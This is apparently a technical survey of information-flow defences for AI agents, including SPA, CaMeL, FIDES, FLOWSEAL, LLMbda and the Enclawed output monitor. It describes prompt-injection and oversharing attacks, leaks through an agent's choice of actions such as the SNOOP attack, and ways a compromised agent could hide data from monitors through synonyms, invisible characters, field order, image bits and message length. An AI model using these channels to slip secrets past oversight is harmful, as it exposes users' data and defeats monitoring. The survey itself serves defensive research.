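An agent that remembers earlier work needs labels that last as long as its memory. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker wrote the invoice, the account number is still the attacker's on Tuesday, even if the saved copy contains no instructions.

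SPA's planner must produce a complete plan before any tool runs, as in the related system CaMeL. The plan is written in a small language with six kinds of step, so a checker can work out the labels throughout and reject the plan if any call would break a policy. The planner can't try again after a rejection. When a plan runs, SPA stores each result with its label and a short description. On Tuesday the planner receives the description but not the invoice. If its plan retrieves the invoice, the original label is still attached, and a payment tool that requires trusted input rejects the account number. Unlike FIDES with its typed labels, SPA makes no exception for answers in a fixed format, and all output from the isolated model is as untrusted as its input.

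Girrens and Wang tested SPA with the small model GPT-5.4-nano, on AgentDojo and on a version of it that spreads each task over several requests:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, label checks off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| AgentDojo, label checks on | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests, label checks off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Several requests, label checks on | 0.2% | 35.3% |

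On the original benchmark of 949 attacks, the label checks stopped four that would otherwise have succeeded, and they lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. Few attacks were left for the checks to stop because the agent planned its actions before reading any untrusted data. The completion rate fell because a tool that rejects an attacker's account number also rejects the number on a genuine invoice.

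The benefit for stored data is harder to judge because, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge, their attack is a weak test of delayed injections. Even when they let the planner read stored values directly, with label checks off, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. To recover some of the lost tasks, they suggest labelling individual fields, setting separate requirements for each argument, or raising trust after an explicit check. For example, a company could compare the account number with its own list of suppliers.

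### Oversharing without an injection

An outsider may not need to inject anything if the agent will answer a well-framed request. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that knows a man's mental health diagnosis and receives messages from his ex-wife. She invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, without asking for the diagnosis. In 105 scenarios of this kind, each run three times, agents leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items even though they were instructed to verify identity and obtain consent before disclosing anything. The agents treated the request as ordinary collaboration and never started the consent procedure.

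The defence that Shim and colleagues propose, FLOWSEAL, reduced this to 0.5%. It labels records with their owner, using information such as email senders and document permissions. Ordinary code between the agent and its tools tracks which protected records the agent has read. When the agent tries to write to someone without authorisation, this code sends the records and the proposed text to a separate model, which must answer SAFE or BLOCKED. That model never receives the conversation, so the requester can't argue with it directly. (Shim and colleagues criticise FIDES for leaving enforcement to the language model, but in the design of Costa and colleagues ordinary code makes the policy decision there too.)

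FLOWSEAL's labels ensure that a check takes place, but its accuracy depends on the judgement of the separate language model. The formal proof of confidentiality does not cover that model's errors. When Shim and colleagues replaced the model with a rule that always answers BLOCKED, the agent completed none of its harmless tasks. With a rule that always answers SAFE, the leak rate rose to 24.9%.

On harmless tasks that required no sensitive data, the agent completed 72.4% with the full FLOWSEAL system, close to the 75.9% with the best prompt-based defence. A separate test covered cases where disclosure was the right outcome and the owner would consent if asked. There, agents with FLOWSEAL asked for consent less often and disclosed only 32.7% of the items, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences tested.

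Shim and colleagues also warn that an attacker could split one fact across several writes that each look harmless to the checker, the same accumulation problem as with yes/no answers. In another of their attacks, the requester lists true and invented facts on a shared page and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the requester learns which facts are true from the entries that remain. This attack leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items under the identity-and-consent instructions and 2.3% with FLOWSEAL.

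## Leaks through the agent's choice of action

An agent can leak a secret even when every call it makes passes a label check. Suppose a confidential email tells the mailbox assistant whether a merger is going ahead. A public web search has already returned two pages, one about combining pension schemes and one about hiring, and the assistant fetches whichever is more useful to its user. Both addresses are public data, and neither request contains any text from the email. But a company that hosts both pages can tell from the assistant's choice whether the merger is going ahead.

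This is an implicit flow, in which information escapes through the choice of action rather than the data the action carries. The confidentiality policy in FIDES, the label-tracking agent described above, would permit either request. If the main model has read the email, FIDES labels the model's request as secret, but the policy checks only the labels on the arguments, and addresses held in hidden variables keep their own public labels.

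### Explicit secrecy and non-interference

FIDES provides explicit secrecy, which, unlike non-interference, allows implicit flows. The definitions of both properties compare two versions of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, which have the same public data but may have different secrets (written d₁ ≈ d₂). In the example, the merger is on in d₁ and off in d₂, and the public data includes the web host's log.

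For explicit secrecy, take the steps that the agent actually performed starting from d₁, and call their combined effect on the data g. Then apply the same steps to d₂:

if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

The assistant started from d₁ and fetched the pensions page. Repeating that fetch on d₂ adds the same line to the host's log, so the run satisfies the definition. A run that fetches the hiring page satisfies it for the same reason, and the definition does not require comparing the two runs.

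Non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described in 1982, lets the agent make its own choices in both cases:

if d₁ ≈ d₂, then run(d₁) ≈ run(d₂)

The log now shows the pensions page in one case and the hiring page in the other, so the assistant fails.

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy for FIDES because they considered non-interference too restrictive, since it would essentially forbid any call that may write to a public place after any call that may read a secret. For example, an assistant couldn't look up a train time after opening the mailbox. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks data in Android apps, make the same compromise. They accept that someone who sees the sequence of calls may still infer "limited information", and they leave timing and the length of network packets outside their model.

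### What a website can learn from an agent's choices

Even a few bits may reveal a lot about the user. In the web-browsing study described above, Liang and colleagues also combined many single choices into an attack called SNOOP. A link on an ordinary web page leads the agent to the attacker's site, which offers references on several topics. The agent requests the one that suits its task, and the site then offers narrower topics. For a question about why flu can be more dangerous than Covid-19 for children, the agent might choose biological mechanisms over clinical outcomes, and then immune response over other mechanisms, without ever sending the question itself.

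The researchers tested four agents, each with three different models, on 500 questions from Stack Exchange and 378 conversation turns with 26 fictional users. They used a saved copy of the web and added their link to about 2,600 pages that agents had visited early in preliminary runs. A real attacker would have to get a link onto pages like these without preliminary runs to identify them.

The site obtained a usable sequence of choices for 94% of the questions and 83% of the conversation turns. From these, SNOOP recovered the main concepts with F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.79, and personal facts about the fictional users with a score of 0.80. (F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true items found, and 1 is perfect.) The concept scores leave out cases where the site obtained nothing. A separate test of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 counted such cases as failures, and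 the scores were 0.81 for the questions and 0.80 for the conversations. With random choices in place of Codex's, they fell to 0.10 and 0.09, so most of the information came from the choices.

SNOOP needed about 6.5 attempts per question. If each page offers four options, 6.5 choices carry at most 13 bits, enough to distinguish 8,192 topics. Offering more options at once didn't help. Going from four options to sixteen raises the maximum per choice from two bits to four, but the share of correct readings fell from 93.8% to 50%. By the estimate used earlier for the four-option test, the information per trial would drop from about 1.5 bits to 1.0.

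FIDES lowered the scores by only 0.02 to 0.03, as expected, because explicit secrecy doesn't cover this kind of leak. FIDES also labels the user's request as public by default, and the request is much of what SNOOP recovers. A stricter rule about the agent's choices would therefore protect the request only if the developer first labelled it as secret.

### CaMeL: a plan written as code

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) has the model decide what to do before it sees any untrusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the CaMeL paper, describes the design. A privileged model reads only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools and other parts of the environment, then writes a Python program for the task. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which data each value depends on, and checks a policy before each tool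 call. To process untrusted text, the program calls an isolated model, as FIDES does.

An injected email can't add a tool call to this program. But if the program has branches, the data it reads can determine which ones it takes. A program with ten independent yes/no branches can therefore leak up to ten bits, even though it is fixed in advance.

Attackers can also use branches to control the agent, by feeding it data that selects the branch they want. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one attack, a fake cookie pop-up exploits a routine step that the plan already contains. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) defines data-flow integrity, the property that rules this out. It requires that untrusted data not select the branch or set any security-critical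 detail of an outside action. Non-interference is the corresponding requirement for secret data.

CaMeL does block the simplest implicit flows. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, give the example of a program that emails an attacker only if a customer's bank balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL treats everything inside that branch as dependent on the balance, so it refuses to send the email. However, they found a gap involving branches that a program skips. Suppose a program has two variables, A and B, which both start out true and public:

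1. If the balance exceeds the threshold, set A to false.
2. If A is true, set B to false.
3. If B is true, send the email.

If the balance is high, A becomes false and secret, and the program skips the assignment in step 2. B stays true and public, so the email goes out. If the balance is low, step 2 sets B to false and no email goes out. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program assigns to it, so B's label doesn't reflect what the skipped assignment reveals about the balance. Fenton described this problem in 1974.

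Another gap is in the ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter, which retries failed runs. Whether a policy blocked a run can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit, and the loop doesn't track this information. Repeated attempts could leak an entire key. Garby and colleagues report that the CaMeL paper acknowledges the problem and that CaMeL censors error messages to reduce it, but without a formal guarantee.

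CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together, because one agent's untrusted data may become another's instructions. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent summarised a database that contained an injection and passed the summary to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the summary as its user's request and wrote a plan that also emailed the data to the attacker. All three agents used CaMeL, though without data policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On a benchmark for groups of agents, this reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%, from 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL on its own and 12.9% without CaMeL.

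### Labelling the decision as well as the data

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to close the gaps they found in CaMeL. Its interpreter labels every value and keeps a label for the current point in the program, which reflects the data used in the decisions that led there. When the program branches on a secret, this label becomes secret until the branch ends, and anything the program produces inside the branch gets a label at least as strict. In the merger example, an address that is public outside the branch becomes secret inside it, and a web tool that accepts only public data refuses the call.

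To prevent leaks through skipped branches, LLMbda also forbids a program from adding to a public conversation with the model while it is in a secret branch. Garby and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that tells the model to remember that x is false, and then corrects this to true only if a secret is true. LLMbda stops the program before it sends the correction. Relabelling the conversation as secret when the correction is sent wouldn't be enough, because the conversation would remain public whenever the program skipped the correction.

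Stopping the program can reveal up to one bit. LLMbda limits this leak by putting the agent's retry loop inside the language, where labels carry over from one attempt to the next. A defender who adds an outside program that automatically restarts stopped agents could recreate CaMeL's problem.

The main theorem is a form of non-interference that allows for unfinished runs and for the randomness of a model's answers. Take two starting points that look the same to an observer. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that a run from each one finishes with result q, as far as the observer can see. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem guarantees a third set, also adding up to at most 1, that is at least as large as μ and ν for every result. If all runs finish, μ and ν must therefore be identical. Otherwise,

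½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (u + v) / 2

where u and v are the probabilities that a run doesn't finish. If 2% of runs fail to finish with one secret and 4% with the other, the difference is at most 3%.

The proof constructs the third set from an imaginary run that skips each computation as soon as its label becomes secret. This run doesn't depend on the secret, and it produces every visible result at least as often as the real runs do. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a run. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. The formal model has no clock, so the theorem doesn't cover timing.

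The strict rules make ordinary programming harder. If an attempt fails after reading untrusted data, the error message is untrusted too, and so is any new plan based on it. The test agent, Randori, therefore tries out plans on artificial data until one works, and only then runs it on the real account. Its plans can also mark chosen pieces of untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem guarantees that this relabelling can't leak secrets, although it can let an injection through.

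Garby and colleagues ran Randori and CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, and no attack, the results were:

| | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| Randori, label checks on | 36 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 |

Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment based on a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the ability to mark data as trusted, Randori blocked this attack but completed fewer tasks, for example 30 instead of 36 with Qwen3.7-plus. These tests measure resistance to injections, so they don't show how often the rules about secrets would block useful work.

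TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), checks an agent's code before running it. The compiler rejects code that processes classified data in a function that can print, write files or use the network. A function can still branch on a secret, but neither branch can contact an outsider. Rejecting a program also reveals nothing about the secrets, because the program hasn't read them yet.

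### Loops, errors and fixed sequences

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose less drastic changes that would keep CaMeL's basic design. They report no tests of these changes. Their account of CaMeL also needs some caution, because the paper they cite for it is a different one, about poisoned training data.

If a program fetches the same page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can read the server's log can learn the number by counting the requests. Tallam and Miller suggest rejecting such loops or capping them. A cap of 15 requests still allows 16 possible counts, including zero, so the loop can leak up to four bits. To remove the leak, the program would have to make all 15 requests every time and ignore the results it doesn't need. Tallam and Miller also suggest combining the requests into one, which hides the count only if the combined request always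 looks the same. Another option is a strict mode that blocks calls that change something, or asks the user to confirm them. This could miss the leak, because fetching a page may not count as a change even though the request appears in the server's log.

Errors can also leak secrets, since a program that crashes only when a secret meets some condition leaks one bit per run. Tallam and Miller propose that each operation return either a result or an error as an ordinary value, so that the program continues in both cases. This stops the crash from leaking the bit, but the bit still leaks if the program's next outside call depends on whether it received an error. The change may also be hard to make everywhere. Randori uses operations of this kind, but Garby and colleagues found that they couldn't capture many runtime errors this way.

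Finally, Tallam and Miller propose making tool calls in a fixed sequence with fixed timing. The fixed sequence prevents the choice, number and order of calls from leaking secrets. This is the most complete of the changes, but it works only for tasks that need the same calls whatever the secrets are.

### Choosing the calls before reading the secrets

Suppose the assistant may request five different pages from a site with 20 permitted pages. It has 20 choices for the first page, 19 for the second and so on, which gives 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 possible sequences. The table shows how much each restriction reduces the leak.

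| What the secret can influence | Possible sequences | Most they can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Which pages, their order, and whether to stop early | 1,984,001 | 20.9 bits |
| Which five pages and their order | 1,860,480 | 20.8 bits |
| Which five pages, always in alphabetical order | 15,504 | 13.9 bits |
| Only the order of five preset pages | 120 | 6.9 bits |
| Nothing: five preset pages in a preset order | 1 | 0 bits |

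An assistant that can freely choose the pages and their order can leak a 256-bit key in 13 such sessions. If it has to fix the whole sequence before it reads any secrets, the sequence can't carry information about them. The plan must not contain branches that change the sequence later, so a checker has to look for these before the run starts.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the stored data contains. One of their examples is summarising the three latest emails and sending the summary to a colleague. The agent always reads, summarises and sends, so its choice of calls can't leak information about the emails, although the summary's wording, length and timing still can. Completing whatever is due today in a to-do app is data-dependent, because the agent must read the list to know which tools to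 use.

Non-interference is less demanding than this because it restricts only what outsiders can observe. An agent can read a confidential email and then decide which entry to add to a private calendar. It can also research a topic and then open the confidential files, as long as it makes no outside requests after that.

Liang and colleagues apply this idea to browsing with a defence called Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval. When the agent opens a page, the software downloads everything the page links to, regardless of the task, and the agent chooses among the local copies. If the agent needs something else, the software mixes that request with randomly chosen ones and shuffles the order. This reduced SNOOP's score from 0.89 to 0.39 for the questions and from 0.80 to 0.39 for personal facts. SNOOP still found most of the true concepts, but they were among many false ones. The defence more than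 quadrupled the number of page downloads and increased the time spent on model calls by about 30%.

The later, mixed requests still depend on what the agent needs, so they leak some information. An attacker who watches one user for weeks could look for recurring topics. A hijacked agent could also repeat a signal until it stood out from the random requests, so these tests on ordinary agents probably understate what it could leak.

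For some tasks, the secret has to determine the outside call. Examples include booking a flight for a date in a private calendar, looking up a drug named in a patient's record, and replying only to the outsiders whose emails need an answer. Strict non-interference rules out these tasks. Downloading all the alternatives can sometimes hide the choice, for instance if the drug is one of 20 in a public reference work. This doesn't work for the flight, because the airline has to know which date to book.

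## Normalising the content of outputs

An assistant that fixes its sequence of calls before reading any secrets can still hide data in the text it sends. A project summary can open with "The launch is on schedule" or "We're on track to launch". Both tell the manager the same thing, but the choice between them can carry one bit. Normalisation removes that bit by rewriting both sentences into one standard form before the message leaves the gateway.

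### One form for each meaning

If the gateway rewrites N outputs that mean the same to the reader into one form, an accomplice receives the same text whichever one the agent chose, and the capacity of that choice falls from log₂ N bits to zero. The gateway does this to every message, so it doesn't have to work out which ones contain hidden data.

Incomplete normalisation rules leave a smaller channel. If a summary contains 50 independent choices between two equivalent words and the rules cover 45 of them, the other five can still carry five bits per summary.

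Network engineers have long used the same principle. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) distinguishes passive wardens, which monitor traffic and report problems, from active wardens, which alter it. Most active wardens use a normaliser, which might reset certain bits in each packet's header. A normaliser can alter traffic only as much as users will accept. *Steganography in Modern Smartphones and Mitigation Techniques* (2014) warns that aggressive normalisation degrades the service, and so doesn't consider it a definitive solution. Text is harder to normalise than packets because no technical standard defines which differences in wording matter to a manager, as one does for the meaning of header bits.

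### Invisible characters and field order

The safest rules remove differences that readers can't see. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no width and markers that change the direction of text. It also gives separate numbers to letters that look identical, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "o". A gateway can delete the invisible characters and replace each look-alike letter with the ordinary one.

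Metere calls this step lossless because the displayed message stays the same. That is accurate for most English text, but not for every language. Persian spelling uses a zero-width character inside some words, and many emoji are made of simpler emoji joined by another zero-width character. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike would corrupt a message in Russian. A multilingual gateway therefore needs exceptions. It should check that each exception appears only where the language calls for it, because otherwise the exceptions could themselves be used as a covert channel.

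An agent can also hide information in the order of fields in structured data. JSON, a common format for exchanging data, stores values in named fields, and software normally ignores the order of the fields. Six fields can be arranged in 6! = 720 ways, enough to carry up to 9.5 bits. Sorting the fields by name removes this channel and takes almost no computation. Sorting would destroy the meaning of a list whose order matters, such as a ranking of priorities, but the mailbox assistant could always list its three milestones by date.

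### Spacing and synonyms

Other rules change what the reader sees. Reducing every run of spaces to one space, and every "!!!" to "!", stops an agent from encoding data in the number of repeated characters. But reducing spaces also breaks tables aligned with them and programs in languages such as Python, where indentation is part of the code.

Word choice can carry more data. One stage of Metere's monitor replaces listed synonyms with one standard word and also standardises contractions and the use of active or passive voice. Metere tested it on four ways of hiding data in these choices, with 40 trials of each. The receiver recovered nearly all the hidden data without this stage, but did no better than chance with it.

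However, these results apply only to choices the rules cover. An attacker who knows the list can use synonyms that aren't on it. Network wardens have the same weakness, even when they keep changing which rules are active. According to *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels* (2021), the communicating parties can still detect the warden's strategy, because it has a limited number of rules.

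A longer list also causes more mistakes, since few synonyms are exact. In *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*, Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025) used an automatic synonym tool to attack hidden messages. The tool sometimes replaced "not" with "non", and other substitutions changed the meaning of sentences. In a contract or a medical note, such an error could do more harm than the leak.

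### The Enclawed monitor

Metere's monitor is part of Enclawed, a system for running AI agents. Metere works for the company that makes Enclawed, so the results below come from the company's own tests of its product.

Every outgoing text message goes through the monitor's stages in a fixed order. A stage can pass the message on, rewrite it, delay it or block it, and a block is final. If a stage crashes while enforcing its rules, the monitor blocks the message.

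The character clean-up runs first, so the later stages work on standardised text. Detectors then look for passwords and other labelled secrets, blocks of encoded data, and repeats of an earlier message with only cosmetic changes. They run before the stages that alter spacing and wording so that they measure what the agent tried to send. The last stages control the timing and rate of messages.

Enforcing every rule from the first day would damage legitimate messages, such as those containing code or tables, so by default the monitor only cleans up characters and blocks secrets. It records what the other stages would have done. After reviewing these records, the operator can switch on enforcement for each destination.

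To test the monitor, Metere wrote two programs for each channel: one hides random bits in a harmless message, and the other tries to recover them from what the monitor sends. The table shows how much of each content channel's capacity the monitor removed, based on 20 trials per channel in each setting.

| Where the data was hidden | Default setting | Full enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width and other invisible characters | 100% | 100% |
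| Variation selectors (invisible codes that set a character's style) | 100% | 100% |
| Text-direction markers | 100% | 100% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 100% |
| Order of JSON fields | 100% | 100% |
| Number of spaces | 0% | 100% |
| Repeated punctuation | 0% | 100% |
| Choice of synonym | 0% | 100% |
| Encoded block of data | 0% | 100% |

By default, the monitor flagged every message in the last four rows but sent it with the hidden data intact. It may also raise many false alarms. The perfect detection rate doesn't measure this, because all the test messages contained hidden data. A detector that flagged every message containing a listed synonym would also have caught every message in the synonym test.

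Twenty trials is a small number, but this matters less than usual because the main stages follow fixed rules. A rule that deletes every zero-width character will do so in every message. A more serious limitation is that Metere wrote both the attacks and the defences, and the attacks use the carriers that the defences were built to remove. The results therefore show that the stages work as designed, but not how much an attacker could send with other carriers. Metere invites others to add new attacks to the benchmark.

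One illustration in the paper shows the character clean-up removing extra spaces, but in the default results the channel that uses extra spaces stayed open. The paper also says that its average reduction of 60.2% in the default setting covers eleven channels, but the results list only ten, including one for timing.

Full enforcement has drawbacks that aren't in the table. The detector for encoded data is designed to overestimate how much a message could be hiding, so the monitor may delay or block a message because of a legitimate attachment or a random reference number. The monitor also checks only the text of a message, so interactive buttons and delivery data need separate checks.

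### Hidden text that no detector can recognise

A defender who blocks only suspicious-looking messages and leaves the rest unchanged can stop data hidden in extra spaces or invisible characters, which leave obvious traces. This approach fails against the strongest forms of steganography, the practice of hiding the existence of a message.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 ways to hide data in text and 60 ways to detect it. Older methods change an existing text, for example by swapping synonyms. They can hide little data, and statistical tests can often detect the changes. Newer methods use a language model to write the text from scratch.

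A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and normally uses random numbers to pick one according to these probabilities. Steganography replaces the random numbers with encrypted data to hide a message in the text. Encrypted data looks random to anyone without the key, so with a suitable method every token keeps its original probability.

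*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) gives the usual definition of perfect security:

D_KL(P_c ‖ P_s) = 0

Here P_c is the probability distribution of ordinary texts, and P_s is the distribution of texts with hidden data. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between them and is zero only if they are identical. Any detector flags some set A of texts. If the distributions are identical, then P_s(A) = P_c(A) for every A. A detector that catches 90% of the texts with hidden data therefore also flags 90% of the ordinary ones, and more training data or computing power cannot change this.

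A weaker definition, computational security, allows the distributions to differ as long as no practical algorithm can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. Yan and colleagues compare six methods with security proofs, four of which leave the model's probabilities unchanged at every step.

These proofs compare the hidden text only with the normal output of the same model, so they don't cover an email that is out of place or goes to an unexpected recipient. Yan and colleagues also list practical obstacles. Two computers may calculate slightly different probabilities from the same model, and the receiver's software may split the text into tokens differently. Many methods need direct access to the model's probabilities, although *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) describes one that needs only samples of the model's output.

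An injected email usually gives an attacker no control over how the assistant's model picks its tokens. The danger is greater if the attacker can run code in the agent's compartment, as Zhao and colleagues assume, or has tampered with the model. Detectors can still catch cruder ways of hiding data, and Yan and colleagues consider detectors based on large language models underexplored. But the defender also needs examples of innocent text for comparison. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that such examples are not feasible to obtain for the reasoning of language models.

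### Rephrasing by a second model

Rephrasing can destroy hidden data without first detecting it. The gateway sends the agent's message to another language model, which expresses the same content in new words. This can remove patterns in phrasing and sentence structure that a list of synonyms would not cover.

Metere's monitor can use a rephraser instead of the synonym stage. The model gets a fixed prompt with an instruction to treat the message purely as data. Rephrasing takes time and money, and the same message may come out differently each time. The message may also contain an injection aimed at the rephraser, and Metere acknowledges that the fixed prompt reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. If the model is unavailable, the monitor sends the original text, so an attacker who can make the rephraser fail can bypass it.

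Metere didn't benchmark the rephraser, but argues that it is stronger than the synonym stage by construction because it regenerates the whole message. This doesn't follow, because the new text still depends on the old one and the model may keep a word that the synonym stage would certainly have replaced.

Independent tests of rephrasing have had mixed results. Perry and colleagues built two systems for hiding messages in text, one based on word choice and the other on the meaning of each passage. In tests of the word-based system on 12 texts, each containing three hidden bits, recovery declined quickly once a model had paraphrased more than about 5% of the text. The meaning-based system recovered its messages perfectly at every level tested, from 1% to 50%.

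In another test of the meaning-based system, Perry and colleagues paraphrased 1,000 whole messages and checked whether one hidden bit survived in each. Using two different methods to read the bit from the message's meaning, they found that it survived in 87.6% and 91.6% of messages. These rates were 77.1% and 83.8% when the messages formed a single long conversation. If errors affect zeros and ones equally, the capacity is 1 − H(p) bits per message, where p is the survival rate, which gives between 0.22 and 0.58 bits. Paraphrasing therefore slows an attacker but doesn't stop them. Even with ideal error correction, they would need roughly 440 to 1,140 messages to leak a 256-bit key.

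Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found a similar weakness in the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering. They hid messages of about five bits in the kinds of reasoning step that appeared, rather than in the wording. After a model rewrote the reasoning, a receiver still recovered 30% to 99% of the messages exactly, depending on the model and the type of question. When the messages were hidden in set phrases instead, the receiver still recovered 12% to 90%.

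Zhou and May then told the rewriting model which kind of step carried the signal and instructed it to remove that behaviour. On science questions, this reduced exact recovery from between 89% and 99% to between 20% and 41% across three models. A real defender would rarely know what to remove. The results also depended heavily on the rewriting model: on maths questions, the effect of switching to another one ranged from a 38-point fall in the recovery rate to a 29-point rise. These tests used reasoning rather than email, so the percentages may not carry over to the mailbox assistant, but they are a good reason to test a rephraser on the messages it will handle.

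Some hiding methods are designed to survive edits. *STEAD* (2026) proves that text carrying its hidden data is computationally indistinguishable from ordinary model output and that the data survives a limited amount of tampering. A complete rewrite may well exceed that limit.

A rephraser that preserves meaning cannot remove a signal carried by the meaning. Suppose a summary could reasonably include or omit each of four details. The assistant then has 2⁴ = 16 acceptable summaries, and its choice among them can carry four bits even if the rephraser standardises the wording perfectly. To reduce the leak further, the defender has to restrict what the assistant may say.

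### Templates and schemas

A template fixes the text except for a few blanks. The mailbox assistant's summary might become "Status: [on schedule, at risk or late]. Next milestone: [one of 30 dates]." This allows 3 × 30 = 90 different messages, which can carry at most 6.5 bits each, so a 256-bit key takes at least 40 messages. The attacker's code can't raise this limit, because it depends only on the number of permitted messages.

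A hijacked assistant can still send a signal by reporting a false status or date. The gateway can't detect this from the message alone, though the manager may notice the error. Trusted software could instead fill in the blanks from the project database, so that the assistant has no control over the content.

A schema similarly restricts structured data by listing the permitted fields and the values each may contain. In AgenticOS, the proposed operating system for agents, the gateway strictly checks every field against a schema. Fields for binary data, such as files, are tied to a declared digest so that an agent can't use them to smuggle another kind of connection through the gateway.

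A schema limits leaks only if its fields are narrow. If a comment field accepts any text, a comment full of hidden data will pass. Adding a comment field of 100 lower-case letters or spaces to the template above would raise its maximum from 6.5 bits to about 482. The gateway also has to write each value in one format, because an agent could otherwise signal by choosing between "3 May" and "03/05", or between 5 and 5.0.

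Checking a field takes little time, but someone must design a template for each kind of message, and the agent can't use a template to report a problem the designer didn't foresee. If the summary is too stiff, a second model can turn the approved fields into prose. Unlike a rephraser, this model never receives the agent's wording, so the agent can influence the text only through its choice of values.

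### Images and sound

Images and recordings contain far more detail than people notice, which gives an agent more room to hide data. Metere's monitor includes filters for both, but the surrounding software has to route media through them.

In a typical digital image, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. An attacker can encode data by changing these values by one or two, which is invisible. The filter reduces the 256 levels to 64, which changes each value by at most two. In Metere's tests, a receiver could then do no better than chance at reading data hidden in either of the two lowest binary digits of the blue value. An attacker could move the data to the next digit, where it would survive. Reducing the levels to 32 would counter this but damage the image more visibly.

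The filter has to treat every pixel. If it skips a random quarter of them, the receiver reads those correctly and guesses half of the rest correctly, for an overall accuracy of 25% + ½ × 75% = 62.5%.

Overall brightness is harder to deal with. An agent could encode data by sending lighter and darker images, but giving them all the same brightness would ruin them. The filter instead rounds each image's average brightness to one of eight levels, which limits this channel to three bits per image. The agent could also encode data in the order of the images. For unsigned images, the monitor can prevent this by sorting them by their digital fingerprints.

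The audio filter removes sounds outside the range of human hearing and sounds much fainter than the rest of the recording. It can't safely remove audible tones that encode data, because doing so would also damage speech and music. Metere considers it infeasible to distinguish such tones reliably from speech and music by analysing the sound.

The monitor therefore exempts media from filtering if an approved program has signed it cryptographically and it is of a permitted type, such as a chart or synthesised speech. The system fixes the list of trusted signing keys and permitted types when it starts. However, if an attacker takes over an approved program, that program can sign images full of hidden data until someone restarts it.

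## Padding outputs to hide their length

A gateway that gives every summary the same wording may still send summaries of different lengths. The assistant can report one milestone or four, and anyone who can measure the message's length can tell the difference. Label checks don't prevent this because they approve or refuse a message regardless of its size.

Encryption doesn't prevent it either. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, a study from Microsoft, give the rule for modern encrypted web connections:

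size of encrypted data = size of original data + C

Encryption adds only a small constant to a message's length, so an eavesdropper on the network can work out the length without reading the message. An accomplice who receives the message can open it and count the characters.

Padding adds filler so that outputs of different lengths look equally long. This hides the length of the real text from the eavesdropper, who sees only the total, but not from an accomplice who reads the message and can see where the real text stops. Against the accomplice, the gateway has to standardise the length of the text itself. The status template described earlier needs no extra rule, because its limit of 6.5 bits per message already includes the information carried by length. For free text, the gateway could require exactly 200 words, although the agent could still encode information in its choice of words.

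Existing designs for agents don't resolve how to hide output length. In AgenticOS, Zhao and colleagues' gateway pads all outgoing content, but this doesn't hide the length from a recipient who can separate the filler from the text. Metere lists message size among the carriers a compromised agent could use, but none of the Enclawed monitor's ten text stages pads messages, and the published tests don't include size.

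### Size classes and what they cost

Suppose the assistant can send messages of 1 to 4,096 bytes. There are 2¹² possible lengths, so the length of each message can carry 12 bits. The gateway can reduce this by padding each message up to one of a few permitted sizes, called size classes. An observer who sees only the padded size then learns at most log₂(n) bits per message, where n is the number of classes. The table compares several padding rules, and its overhead column assumes that all 4,096 lengths are equally common.

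| Padding rule | Possible sizes | Most a length can carry | Extra data sent | Messages needed to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 12 bits | 0% | 22 |
| Padmé (explained below) | 108 | 6.8 bits | 2.1% | 38 |
| Next multiple of 256 bytes | 16 | 4 bits | 6.2% | 64 |
| Next power of two | 13 | 3.7 bits | 33% | 70 |
| Always 4,096 bytes | 1 | 0 bits | 100% | No number is enough |

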